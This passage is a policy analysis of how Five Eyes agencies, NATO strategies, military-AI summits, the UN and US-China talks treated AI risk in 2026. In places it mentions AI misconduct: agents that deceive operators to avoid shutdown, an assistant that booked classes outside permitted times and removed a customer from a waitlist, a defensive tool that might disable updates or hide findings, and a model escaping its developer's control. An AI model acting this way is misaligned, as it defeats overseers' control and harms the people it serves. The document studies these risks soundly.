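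Journalists differed on what was months away. Stanciuc (2026), in *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*, took it to be the public release of such models. Scripps News, in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*, took it to be models' ability to launch attacks that overwhelm government and business defences. The Guardian made the strongest claim, that models able to take down governments were months away, according to The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber ops in months*. None of these claims is in the text. Near the end, the agency heads wrote that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months, which is a milder claim about how often companies should review their plans.

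The agency heads also wrote that AI now lowers the barriers for attackers and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, and that adversaries already use it to move faster. They cited no incident, figure or test result to support these claims, and named no model or hostile state. All six signed the same text, so their signatures do not represent six separate findings. In a Reuters report, *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk*, Satter (2026) called the statement "light on details". The agencies may have kept their evidence secret, or they may have had little beyond what AI developers had already published.

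The practical advice was specific, though familiar. The heads gave companies five actions and admitted that none was new:

1. Reduce the number of systems that outsiders can reach.
2. Install security fixes faster.
3. Deal with old systems that no longer receive support.
4. Limit and check who can access critical systems.
5. Rehearse the response to a breach.

A made-up example shows why old advice might become urgent. Suppose attackers need 40 days to turn a newly announced flaw into a working attack, and a grid operator takes 30 days to install the fix. The operator is safe, but if AI cuts the attackers' time to five days, it is exposed for 25 days even though it patches as fast as before. Faster patching closes that gap but doesn't help against zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the maker has a fix. The agency heads expected more of these, and against them the operator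 depends on the other actions, such as keeping the controls off the internet and containing an intruder quickly.

The heads wrote for boards and executives. They called cyber security a core business risk, appealed to market confidence and investors, and urged companies to give their cyber leaders authority and money. They also asked software vendors to act, but made no specific request of the companies that build frontier models, and they promised no new action by their own governments.

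In June, the agencies also told defenders to use AI because adversaries already do. In May, the same agencies had advised organisations to keep AI agents away from sensitive tasks, which surely include guarding a network. A company can follow both pieces of advice by having a model search its code for flaws while a person decides what to change. But an executive who read only the June statement would not learn that the defensive tool might itself disable updates or hide what it had found.

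### The texts side by side

The table lists the texts in order of publication and codes each one by what its authors wrote. "Failure" means that a government's or company's own AI system goes wrong, whether or not an attacker exploits the fault. An action counts as promised only if the authors committed themselves or their governments to it. The table lists advice to others separately.

| Text | Misuse by adversaries | Failure of one's own AI systems | Loss of control | Action promised |
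|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Country Ministerial, 2024 | Main concern, with five kinds of harm | Brief reference to weaknesses "to and from" AI systems | Absent | Share information on national rules, align work, shape standards |
| Five Country Ministerial, September 2025 | Two mentions: abuse material and terrorism | Absent | Absent | None on AI risk; use AI at borders where possible |
| U.S. Intelligence Community, March 2026 | Prominent, mainly military use and rivalry with China | Brief: reduce risks of autonomy before broad use | Brief: humans must keep control | None |
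| Gabbard, March 2026 | Prominent, with an extortion case | General reference to risks of wide adoption | One sentence on machines that act against American interests | None |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, May 2026 | Prominent | Prominent | Described within an organisation's own systems, without the term | None; detailed advice to organisations |
| Five Eyes cyber security agencies, June 2026 | Main concern | Absent | Absent | None; five actions for companies |
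| Five Country Ministerial, August 2026 | Main concern | Only a general aim of safe and responsible use | Absent, unless it is among the undisclosed characteristics | Work with industry on timely access to frontier models |

Misuse appears in every row, as expected from the threat formula. The May guide is the main evidence against that explanation, because in it security agencies covered unintended behaviour alongside hostile attacks without citing an incident that had forced them to. They were writing for people who run AI systems and need to know how those systems can fail, whatever the cause. The same agencies left unintended behaviour out of their June statement, so what a text covers seems to depend heavily on who will read it.

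The guide also narrows the possible reasons why the ministers did not mention loss of control in August. All five countries had by then endorsed a text about agents that deceive operators to avoid shutdown, so their governments already knew of the idea, although some of the ministers may never have seen the guide. Difficulty agreeing on wording is also a weaker explanation, since officials from all five countries had already agreed on wording for the guide. More likely, interior and security ministers think first about people who intend harm, or they kept the rest of the discussion private.

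Slight evidence suggests that national texts go further than joint ones. The magazine New Business carried advice on agents, given on behalf of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that organisations should plan for "failures, misuse and loss of control". The joint guide describes the same dangers without using the term "loss of control". The difference is slight, and British officials may simply have chosen a shorter phrase for a shorter text.

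### What followed the June statement

In June, CISA cut the time that US officials have to deal with serious flaws in government networks to three days, citing AI threats. Satter dates this order to earlier in the month than the June statement, so the statement can't have caused it. Both probably came from the same worry about new models. The order matches the statement's advice to patch faster, and CISA's acting director, Andersen, signed the statement, so one of the signatories had already acted on the advice before giving it to companies.

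The ministers didn't cite the agency heads' statement in their August communiqué, although the communiqué came later and its promise on access to frontier models was also concerned with cyber defence. The dispute over foreign access to Anthropic's models would have given them enough reason to raise the subject without the statement.

Australia's follow-up is easier to trace, but it refers back to the May guide. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) urged organisations to review the guide. It issued another reminder in August, prompted by an ABC News report the day before that an AI assistant had booked gym classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the agency presented the case as an example of the goal misalignment described in the guide.

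The clearest effect of the June statement itself was publicity. Reuters and several technology outlets covered it within a day, and Muncaster (2026), in *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*, called it a rare call to action. It is harder to tell whether companies then changed anything. If their average patching time fell in July, the statement might have been responsible, but so might CISA's new deadline, the publicity around Anthropic's models, or a serious flaw that appeared that month. Better evidence would be a board minute, a budget decision or a regulator's rule that cites the statement by name.

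Official advice can also influence organisations gradually, through their lawyers. After the May guide, the law firm Crowell & Moring told clients to prepare for rising compliance expectations and to document how they had reduced their risks. The June statement could have a similar effect, though this is still a forecast. After a breach, investors or regulators might ask why a board ignored a public warning from six agency heads.

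The case for urgency was reasonable. Olivia Shen, an AI and national security specialist at the University of Sydney, told CNN that AI capabilities were evolving very rapidly and that another company could soon produce the next highly capable model. Scripps News, which carried her remarks, adds that independent assessments had found some models reaching expert levels of cyber skill. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) linked the warning to a fear that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea might rapidly catch up with American models. Companies also need time to replace old systems, so the warning might have come too late to be useful if officials had waited until they could publish proof. The advice costs little to follow, even if the forecast proves wrong.

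The warning's weakness is that almost nothing could prove it wrong. Satter observed that the officials mostly restated core security advice, and the text doesn't show how much more dangerous they expected the coming months to be. They could have made the claim checkable without revealing a source, for example by giving a probability that within a year a publicly available model would be able to break into a well-defended company network without human help. Executives could then have weighed the warning against the cost of acting on it, and later checked the forecast to decide how much to trust the next warning.

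Shen also thought large corporations would be better prepared because they already invest in security, and that small and medium-sized firms would be "sitting ducks". The agency heads had asked boards to empower their cyber leaders. Many small firms have no cyber leader and depend on their software suppliers to make products secure before selling them. The statement calls in one line for secure design to become standard practice, but sets no deadline.

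## What NATO's strategies and summit texts say about AI risk

NATO's texts on AI are mostly plans for its own forces, which want to use the technology as well as defend against it, whereas the Five Eyes governments wrote mainly to warn or advise others. The main public sources are three NATO strategies, from 2021, 2024 and January 2026, and the declaration that allied leaders issued at Ankara in July 2026.

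### Who decides and who advises

The North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body, can adopt strategies and discuss nearly any danger. Under Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty, an ally can call for consultations whenever it believes its security is under threat. The threat need not come from an enemy, so Norway, for example, could raise an AI model that had escaped its developer's control and entered Norwegian networks. Article 5, the promise of collective defence, applies to an armed attack, so it would not cover an accident.

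Several other bodies advise the Council or carry out its decisions:

- The Military Committee gives it military advice.
- The intelligence staff, called the Joint Intelligence and Security Division, writes assessments, mostly from what allies choose to send it.
- The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board helps allies apply NATO's principles for responsible AI.
- The Digital Policy Committee oversees the modernisation of NATO's networks, data and software.
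- The NATO Communications and Information Agency buys, runs and defends much of the alliance's information technology.

None of the three published strategies makes one of these bodies responsible for assessing AI risk as a whole. However, the allies have released only summaries of the two AI strategies, and the full versions may name one.

Judging by its title, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board is the body most likely to track frontier models. Defence ministers created it in October 2022, and its first task was to write a certification standard for checking AI systems against NATO's principles. That work covers AI that allies build or buy, while the intelligence staff studies what adversaries might do. A frontier model that a private company in an allied country owns and NATO doesn't use doesn't fit clearly into either job. Someone at NATO may still be following such models,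 since a classified instruction to do so would not be public.

The clearest published instruction to monitor technology is in NATO's *Alliance Digital Strategy*, released in January 2026. In it, the allies told the Digital Policy Committee to watch the digital landscape continuously and update the strategy when circumstances change significantly. The stated purpose is to keep NATO's advantage over its competitors. A committee with that purpose might not ask whether an American AI model was safe, though it would want to know whether China had a better one.

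The Digital Strategy requires NATO's own organisations to work towards its objectives and apply its principles. Member governments are only "strongly encouraged" to align with it, but the rules become mandatory when they join the shared networks for NATO-led operations. NATO therefore has authority over an AI tool on its own networks but little over one that the Spanish army uses at home. It has no authority over the company that built either tool except through a contract.

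### The six principles of 2021

Allied defence ministers adopted NATO's first AI strategy in October 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT. In the summary that NATO published, the allies committed themselves to six principles for AI in defence:

- **Lawfulness:** allies develop and use AI in line with national and international law.
- **Responsibility and accountability:** people use judgement and care, and a human is clearly responsible.
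- **Explainability and traceability:** people can understand and review an application to an appropriate degree.
- **Reliability:** each application has explicit, well-defined uses, and testers check its safety, security and robustness within those uses throughout its life.
- **Governability:** operators can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.
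- **Bias mitigation:** developers and users try to minimise unintended bias in applications and data.

The governability principle bears most directly on loss of control. More than four years before the Five Eyes cyber agencies published their guide to AI agents, NATO's members had agreed that a military system might behave in ways nobody intended and that someone must be able to turn it off. This counts against the prediction that security bodies overlook harm that no enemy causes.

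But applying the principle depends on who controls the system. An army that sorts drone footage with software on its own computers can monitor the software and shut it down. If a frontier model runs on a company's servers, NATO can stop using it but can't shut it down for other users.

The reliability principle also suits narrow software better than general-purpose models. Testers can show the footage sorter 10,000 labelled images, count its mistakes and decide whether the error rate is acceptable. A general-purpose model might write code and summarise intelligence reports, and testers would learn little about its summaries from a good score on coding. NATO could satisfy the principle by approving the model for one task at a time, but staff would then have to keep to the approved tasks.

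The allies responded to these concerns with specific but modest measures. They promised that NATO would conduct risk or impact assessments before deploying AI, and they wanted security certification for AI, with audits to "stress-test" it. They also planned regular high-level talks with technology companies, partly to reach a common understanding of the risks.

Most of the other passages about danger concern hostile actors. The allies expected them to exploit defects in allied AI and weaknesses that AI creates in critical infrastructure, and to spread disinformation to make the public distrust military AI.

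### The 2024 revision

NATO published a summary of its revised strategy in July 2024, when generative AI was already in wide use. The allies called it "vital" for NATO to use such technologies, where applicable, "as soon as possible". The revision kept the six principles and added frontier models, which the allies described as multi-purpose and capable of complex tasks. They said the risks of these models differ from those of narrow AI.

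In the 2021 strategy, the allies aimed to "protect and monitor" their AI technologies and protect their ability to innovate. In 2024 they added that they would "manage related risks", which suggests that risk had become more important. They also listed newer worries, including large models' energy use, accountability when people and machines work together, and the problems of using civilian products in war.

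The revision's most promising idea for risk assessment is "360-degree monitoring" of trends in AI and data technology. The allies wanted the monitoring to give them a deeper understanding of AI's opportunities and risks, "including its use by potential adversaries". Since adversary use is only one example, the monitoring could also cover accidents, loss of control, and models that NATO has no plan to buy. The published summary does not specify who does the monitoring, how often they report, or what finding would require a response. NATO's science organisation already publishes reports on technology trends, which could provide some of the information needed.

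The allies were more open about safety than the Five Country ministers have been. They described safety concerns about emerging AI as "significant, particularly for military use", and responded that NATO must remain a proponent of responsible behaviour and use its "convening power" to influence international norms. Norms might restrain other armed forces over time, but they would not help an official who had just learned that a model had evaded its developer's controls.

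The passage is also oddly placed. It opens a section on adversarial interference and adversarial use of AI, and the topics immediately after it are disinformation, election interference and gender-based abuse online. A reader could easily think the safety concerns are about adversaries too, and some drafters may have meant them that way.

Elsewhere in the revision, the allies wrote that their testing facilities need to be able to determine whether an AI application is safe to use. They planned to draw on test centres linked to DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups. They also admitted that NATO needed to better understand who could do such testing, including "public and private AI safety bodies". That phrase would cover Britain's AI Security Institute, which had already begun testing frontier models under an earlier name. NATO could learn what frontier models do by consulting such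 bodies.

By a rough count, the strategy gives equal space to adopting AI and to its risks. Four of its nine desired outcomes mainly concern adoption: finding applications, building AI into allied forces, training staff and making systems work together. Another four deal at least partly with risk, through standards, monitoring, testing and international norms. The ninth covers how AI might combine with other new technologies.

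But the allies gave adoption a stronger mechanism. They asked for "measurable steps" to integrate AI through the NATO Defence Planning Process, the regular cycle in which NATO assigns each ally targets for the forces and equipment it should provide. NATO staff review progress, and an ally can't veto its own targets. The published text includes no comparable process for the outcomes on monitoring and testing. The allies also described the testing network as a way to support the adoption of responsible AI, which makes it partly an adoption measure.

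### The Digital Strategy and Ankara

The Digital Strategy of January 2026 is mainly about networks, cloud services and data, with a small part on AI. The allies wrote that NATO would promote and accelerate the wide use of AI in its digital services "with consideration for" the principles of responsible use. In 2021 they had committed to develop and deploy AI "in accordance with" those principles. The newer wording is weaker, but this may be loose drafting, because the same document lists "adhering to" the principles among its priorities.

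NATO's planned measurements are a better guide to what it wants. One of the strategy's indicators is the gain in operational effectiveness from adopting AI and automated decision aids, and another covers security and privacy controls. None of the published indicators counts AI failures, such as how often a tool gave a commander wrong information or how often operators had to switch one off. The allies said later plans would add more indicators, so one for failures may already exist or be added later.

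They also wanted NATO to "fail fast, learn faster" when it experiments with new technology and fields prototypes. This is sensible for a planning tool on an isolated computer, where a failure wastes an afternoon, but an agent with access to a live network could do harm before anyone had learned much. The strategy contains some protections for that case. Under an approach called Zero Trust, systems keep checking each user and device and give them only the access they need, which should limit the damage an agent can do. Staff will also receive training in working responsibly with AI.

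Six months later, on 8 July, the leaders met in Ankara. The declaration from NATO (2026) contains one clause on AI, at the end of a paragraph about military capabilities. The allies wrote that they were developing a shared "warfighting cloud" and "adopting powerful AI models". They mentioned no AI risk, not even misuse by Russia. NATO (2026) also left AI out of its list of the summit's main announcements. The technology entry in that list covers innovation, better contacts with industry and more than $40 billion for counter-drone capabilities over five years.

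| Text | Action on risk | Action on adoption |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy, 2021 | Assess risks before deployment; be able to deactivate a system; develop security audits | Propose uses for AI; set up new structures and programmes |
| Revised AI strategy, 2024 | Monitor trends; build up testing; influence international norms | Use generative AI as soon as possible; set measurable steps through defence planning |
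| Digital Strategy, January 2026 | Take the principles into account; limit access to systems; train staff in responsible use | Promote and accelerate wide use; measure gains in effectiveness |
| Ankara declaration, July 2026 | None | Adopt powerful AI models |

The summit declaration in the last row is weak evidence of what leaders discussed. It has only six paragraphs, and 32 governments had to accept every sentence. It also leaves out China, but that doesn't mean the allies have stopped talking about China. Some allies had complained about access to American models before the summit, which may be why the leaders mentioned powerful models at all. The declaration does show that the leaders chose adoption when they had room for one public point about AI.

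### Access, trust and money

NATO's next steps matched the Ankara clause. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it was giving NATO access to Daybreak, its cyber security platform. According to *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity*, an AFP news agency report carried by The Straits Times, NATO can use the company's models to review software, investigate suspicious activity, confirm suspected flaws, and develop and test fixes. OpenAI already had similar partnerships with the European Union's cyber security agency and with national agencies in France, Germany and Poland.

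Dylan Browne, who heads NATO's communications agency, called such models "a generational leap in cybersecurity". OpenAI said it was "fully committed" to NATO's principles on responsible AI. Both remarks come from OpenAI's announcement, where neither party had much reason to discuss problems. In the passages AFP quoted, neither said whether NATO had tested the models itself, or whether OpenAI would have to tell NATO if one misbehaved for another customer.

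The arrangement could still improve NATO's knowledge of frontier AI. Cyber staff who use a model every day will learn some of its strengths and faults first-hand instead of relying on a developer's summary. But they will have only the access the company provides, and the American government could interrupt it, as it did with Anthropic's models in June.

OpenAI made its announcement during NATO Edge, a three-day technology conference in Izmir, Turkey. Dependence on private companies was already a concern there, according to The News International's *NATO warns of security risks as AI transforms modern warfare* (2026). The example was Starshield, the military counterpart of SpaceX's Starlink satellite network. Ukraine relies on these networks for battlefield communications, and restrictions on access to Starshield had raised concerns about how much influence a company should have over a war.

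Two senior officers at the conference named trust as a central problem, though they seem to have meant slightly different things. Major General Rainer Beeck, NATO's cyberspace commander, spoke about how to classify data, so his concern was probably who may see it. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads Allied Command Transformation, wanted trust in data sharing and also in "AI agents" and "decision-making tools". Trust in an agent could mean confidence that nobody has hacked it, that it gives correct answers, or that it won't act outside its orders. His quoted remarks are too short to tell which he meant.

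Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber and digital affairs, named Russia, China, North Korea and Iran as the main sources of cyber threats. He said attackers once might have taken years to exploit a newly found software flaw, but AI could cut this to hours or even minutes. *NATO engages OpenAI and Microsoft amid cyber threats from Russia and China* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, reported that NATO's annual spending on cyber defence had grown tenfold, from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

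UNN took that figure from another outlet, Harici, and gave no starting year, so the increase could have taken two years or ten. It cited the threat from the four states and faster attacks as one reason for the growth, but gave no separate figure for AI. Ellermann-Kingombe also stressed human control of AI systems and said that a large cyber attack could justify invoking Article 5. Allies have held that view of cyber attacks since 2014, so it wasn't a new response to AI.

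### Rutte's remarks in December

NATO's foreign ministers met in Brussels on 2 December to discuss Euro-Atlantic security, deterrence and defence, and support for Ukraine (NATO, 2026). At the press conference afterwards, Secretary General Mark Rutte also spoke about AI and other new information technology. According to the Hungarian news site Infostart, he said NATO was doing everything it could to have the tools and information it needed, including by creating a centre that would use allies' experience of cyber attacks and hybrid threats to form a full picture of the current and expected situation. Hybrid threats are hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage and disinformation.

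A centre like that could help with the hidden repetition that misled analysts in the Iraq case. Staff who see reports from many allies side by side are more likely to notice a shared source, provided the allies tell them where the reports came from.

Kárpátalja.ma's *Rutte* has the same passage on AI almost word for word and credits it to MTI, the Hungarian news agency, so the two reports count as one source. Both place the centre in Bosnia, which is not a NATO member. The reporter or an interpreter may have misheard "Mons", the Belgian city near NATO's military headquarters, where the allies agreed in 2024 to set up a cyber defence centre. That is a guess, and neither the location nor Rutte's exact words can be confirmed without NATO's own transcript.

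Even if the report is accurate, the centre would collect accounts of hostile acts. It might well hear about an AI agent that broke into a ministry's network by mistake, because the break-in would look like a cyber attack at first. It probably wouldn't hear about a worrying laboratory result, since nobody would have suffered an attack to report.

### A capability to acquire, or a risk to manage by testing

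On one reading, NATO treats AI mainly as a capability to acquire. Its language on adoption stayed urgent from 2024 to 2026, while safety, once called a "significant" concern, was not mentioned at Ankara. NATO supports adoption through a defence planning process, a performance indicator and a contract or similar arrangement with a leading developer, while its measures on risk are principles, a monitoring task with no publicly named owner and a promise to build up testing. When officials discussed the dangers of AI in late 2026, they spoke mostly about hostile states and faster cyber attacks.

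The other reading is that a military alliance manages risk by testing the AI it adopts. Armed forces already test aircraft and ammunition before use, restrict them to certain conditions and withdraw them if they prove unsafe. The six principles and the planned test centres follow the same pattern. Refusing to adopt AI also has risks. If attackers can exploit a flaw within hours, defenders who search their software by hand will often be too late, and a model that finds the flaw first makes the network safer.

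Officials also argue for moving early because a country that leads in military AI can set the safety standards that others follow. Herzog and Kunertova found that experts in Brussels expected allied investment in military innovation to steer the use of new technologies towards democratic values and human rights. They also cite analysts who fear more accidents and unethical use if autocracies take the lead.

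That argument is plausible for allies, who buy one another's equipment and need it to work together. It is less convincing for Russia and China, which have no obligation to copy NATO's standards and might respond to its progress by rushing their own systems into service. In that case, allied adoption would increase the danger of accidents it was supposed to reduce.

The comparison with aircraft also has a weakness, because a frontier model can harm an ally that never bought it. A faulty jet is dangerous only when someone flies it, so an air force can largely end the danger by grounding it. The alliance could use NATO's tests to decide whether to use a model, but not to decide what to do when the same model causes trouble on someone else's network. The 360-degree monitoring might cover that case, but the public knows less about it than about any other part of NATO's policy.

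On the published evidence, the first reading better describes NATO's priorities in 2026, while the second better describes its formal policy. The two are compatible if NATO tests what it adopts. It would help show whether it does by publishing how many AI systems it has assessed against its principles, whether any failed, and whether a failure ever delayed or stopped a purchase. NATO could do this without revealing a system's weaknesses, and the OpenAI tools would be an obvious place to start.

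## Military AI meetings that reach beyond the alliances

An AI system that escapes onto the internet may end up in a country outside both NATO and Five Eyes. China, which builds both frontier models and military AI, also belongs to neither. Several other meetings include governments outside these alliances, and most publish a text and a list of the states that endorsed it. The lists are useful evidence because each government chose whether to endorse the text, but they don't show whether its armed forces follow it.

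### The AI Partnership for Defense

The Pentagon's AI office, then called JAIC, set up the partnership in 2020 as a lasting forum for "like-minded partners". It invited delegations from Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Israel, Japan, Norway, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Counting the United States, there were thirteen founders, six of which were outside NATO at the time. Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore joined later, bringing the total to sixteen.

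The themes of the meetings suggest that the members mostly discuss how to adopt AI. Delegates to the fifth meeting worked through scenarios about dealing with industry and universities, according to CDAO, the office that replaced JAIC. The seventh, which Norway co-hosted online, was about high-quality data. The tenth, the first held in person, was about putting responsible AI into practice, as the office reported in *In-Person PfD on RAI Ignites Engagement* (2024). The sixteen governments have no obvious shared network for secrets, so they probably kept their online meetings to material they could discuss fairly openly.

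The latest meeting on public record appears to be the eleventh, held on 25 June 2025 on the theme of finding uses for AI and getting results from them (CDAO, 2025). Until then the partners had met about every six months, and at that pace they would have met two or three more times by the end of 2026. CDAO took seven weeks to announce the eleventh meeting, so a few months without an announcement would mean little, but more than a year suggests that the partnership has slowed down or stopped publicising its work.

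### The American declaration

In February 2023 the United States launched its own statement of norms, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* reported that 47 states had endorsed it by November. The number was close to 60 by October 2024, according to a speech by the deputy defense secretary reported in DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024), but China had not endorsed the declaration.

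The endorsing states agreed that people must answer for military AI within a "responsible human chain of command and control", according to the text published by Japan's Foreign Ministry. They also said that armed forces should try to minimise "unintended bias and accidents", as quoted by the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy. They called for rigorous testing throughout a system's life and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, much as NATO's principles do. The first version also asked states to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that sentence before the other governments endorsed the text in November 2023.

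In March 2024 the endorsing states held their first full meeting and formed working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight. It is unclear how active the groups have been since the US administration changed in January 2025. Because the declaration isn't a treaty, governments could stop acting on it without having to withdraw.

### Three summits on military AI

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are separate from the American declaration, although the United States launched it at the first summit. Each summit ended with its own non-binding text.

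| Summit | States attending | States endorsing the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | At least the signatories and Israel | More than 50 or more than 60, depending on the source | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | More than 90 | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 85 | 35 at the summit, 45 on a later list | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

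Sources disagree about how many signatories there were in 2023 and whether China was one of them. Reuters counted more than 60 in a report that the South China Morning Post ran as *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, while RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, gives more than 50. A later Reuters report, which the Pakistani newspaper Dawn ran as *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, implies that China stayed out in 2023 as well as 2024. The 2023 Reuters report names China as a signatory and is the better evidence, since its reporter was writing as the summit ended.

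The signatories in The Hague said that humans should remain responsible for decisions made with AI. Their concerns included unreliable systems, unintended consequences and unintended escalation. In Seoul they went further with a Blueprint for Action, which listed 20 actions and called for safeguards against malfunctions. It also called for human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Just Security, a website on law and security, this provision was the main reason China refused to support the blueprint.

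Pathways to Action, the A Coruña text, affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, encourages clear chains of command, and stresses risk assessments, robust testing and operator training. Its signatories agreed to share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security", as Dawn quotes the text. Each government can therefore decide what to withhold.

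Like NATO's principles, all three texts cover AI that armed forces use, so they would help little if a company's general-purpose model got into a foreign hospital's network.

### Who signed in 2026

The list from Spain's Foreign Ministry shows that 24 of NATO's 32 members signed even though the United States did not. The 21 other signatories include Japan, Kenya, Pakistan and Ukraine. Of the Five Eyes states, only New Zealand and the United States did not sign.

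Waldersee (2026) reports in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that, according to several attendees and delegates, tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The list of endorsing countries partly supports this. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland are missing. All four border Russia and depend heavily on American protection, so they may not have wanted to endorse a text that Washington had refused. But Finland and Norway also border Russia, and both signed, as did Japan and South Korea, which rely on American forces too. The missing governments may have had other reasons, including slow paperwork. The number of endorsements rose from 35 at the summit to 40 later that month and 45 on the Spanish list.

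The signatures are also some evidence against the prediction that allies repeat American judgements, since most NATO members endorsed a text that the American government would not. But allies can form their own views about principles more easily than about what a frontier model can do, because a government doesn't need secret information to decide that weapons should have a human commander.

### Whether a text without legal force is worth having

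The South China Morning Post reported that human rights experts and academics criticised the 2023 text because it wasn't binding and didn't cover weapons such as AI-guided drones. Just Security called the Blueprint an important step forward in awareness but said it gave little detail on how to carry out its 20 actions. The organisers accepted the criticism and planned the 2026 text around implementation. Fewer states signed it. Its practical commitments may have put some governments off, but the transatlantic quarrel happened at the same time, and the signature counts aren't enough to separate the two causes.

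There is still a good case for non-binding texts. A treaty on military AI could take many years, and inspectors would struggle to verify compliance because software is easy to copy and hide. Governments can agree a declaration in months and revise it when the technology changes. A defence ministry with few AI specialists can copy the declaration's sections on testing into its own rules. The summits also bring officers and diplomats together with companies and researchers. At A Coruña, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, ran sessions on putting the principles into practice (UNIDIR, 2026).

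The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, responded to the complaint that restraint helps rivals by telling Reuters that the speed of military AI made work on responsible use more urgent, and that the two "go hand-in-hand". His argument is persuasive for testing, since a commander gains nothing from a drone that attacks the wrong vehicle. It is less persuasive for requiring human approval of each strike, which can slow an army down against an opponent that does not require it.

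The best evidence in defence of the texts would be a change in what armed forces do, such as a new national testing rule that cites one of them, or a ministry delaying a weapon because it failed a test. Without such cases, the texts show agreement on wording and perhaps some growth in awareness. RSIS doubts that there will be another summit and argues that any future summit would have to do more than produce documents.

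### The United Nations

China told the 2023 summit that it would rather work through the United Nations, where it has a permanent seat on the Security Council and every state can take part. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain, with around 160 states in favour and Russia and North Korea against. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI and requested that the Secretary-General collect governments' views. It drew support from far more states than any REAIM text, but required little of them. It did not cover civilian AI, which the UN deals with through separate talks.

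In September 2026 Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, addressed the UN Security Council. Some leaders had already heard from AI executives at a G7 meeting in June, but the Council also includes China and Russia. Such a briefing avoids one weakness of intelligence sharing, because all fifteen members hear the same words directly from the people who build the models. But because rivals and reporters are also listening, an executive can say that the danger is serious but can't safely explain how a model broke into a particular network.

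### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI risk since 2023, and the early talks went badly. In 2024 a large American delegation went to Switzerland hoping to discuss the danger of AI systems running out of control. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed the danger as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to American export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, thought Beijing saw any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

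The United States and China nevertheless agreed in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, China had rejected the Seoul text over similar language. It may have objected to the exact wording, or to accepting such a rule in a forum organised by American allies. Either way, China's refusal to sign in Seoul was a poor guide to what it would accept in private talks with the United States.

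The new Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. The two sides held a first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese news site UDN reported that He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, led the dialogue. Trade officials can reach their leaders quickly, but including AI in trade negotiations also makes it easy for a dispute over chips to delay talks on safety.

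After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington on 23–25 September, the US and Chinese governments both announced that they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold another exchange in November. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed on that term, according to an AFP report in Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua used the term "artificial intelligence" instead in *Urgent* (2026).

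There is no public sign that either side has used the channel, though a government might keep an alert secret. The channel may not be running yet. On 10 November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consultancy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and they would probably need technical staff to handle the messages.

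It is also uncertain whether the November exchange took place. UDN reported that officials had set it for 27 November. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, suggested that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. No report of the meeting seems to have followed. The two sides could have held it quietly or postponed it. Washington had tightened its chip restrictions in mid-November and China had threatened to retaliate, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

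The two presidents discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved", according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). In the same interview he applied the rule to "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover far more than major operations. Neither government has explained how the rule would work or how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. This account of the agreement comes from one American official, although Xi had also called in September for AI to remain under human control.

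### Breadth and candour

Wider meetings spread norms to more countries, but participants are less likely to share sensitive assessments. British officials who might brief their four Five Eyes partners on a dangerous test result would not explain it to 85 delegations in A Coruña. But trust between governments matters more than how many take part. The talks in Switzerland involved only two governments and still made no progress, while the sixteen members of the AI Partnership for Defense could probably speak more freely.

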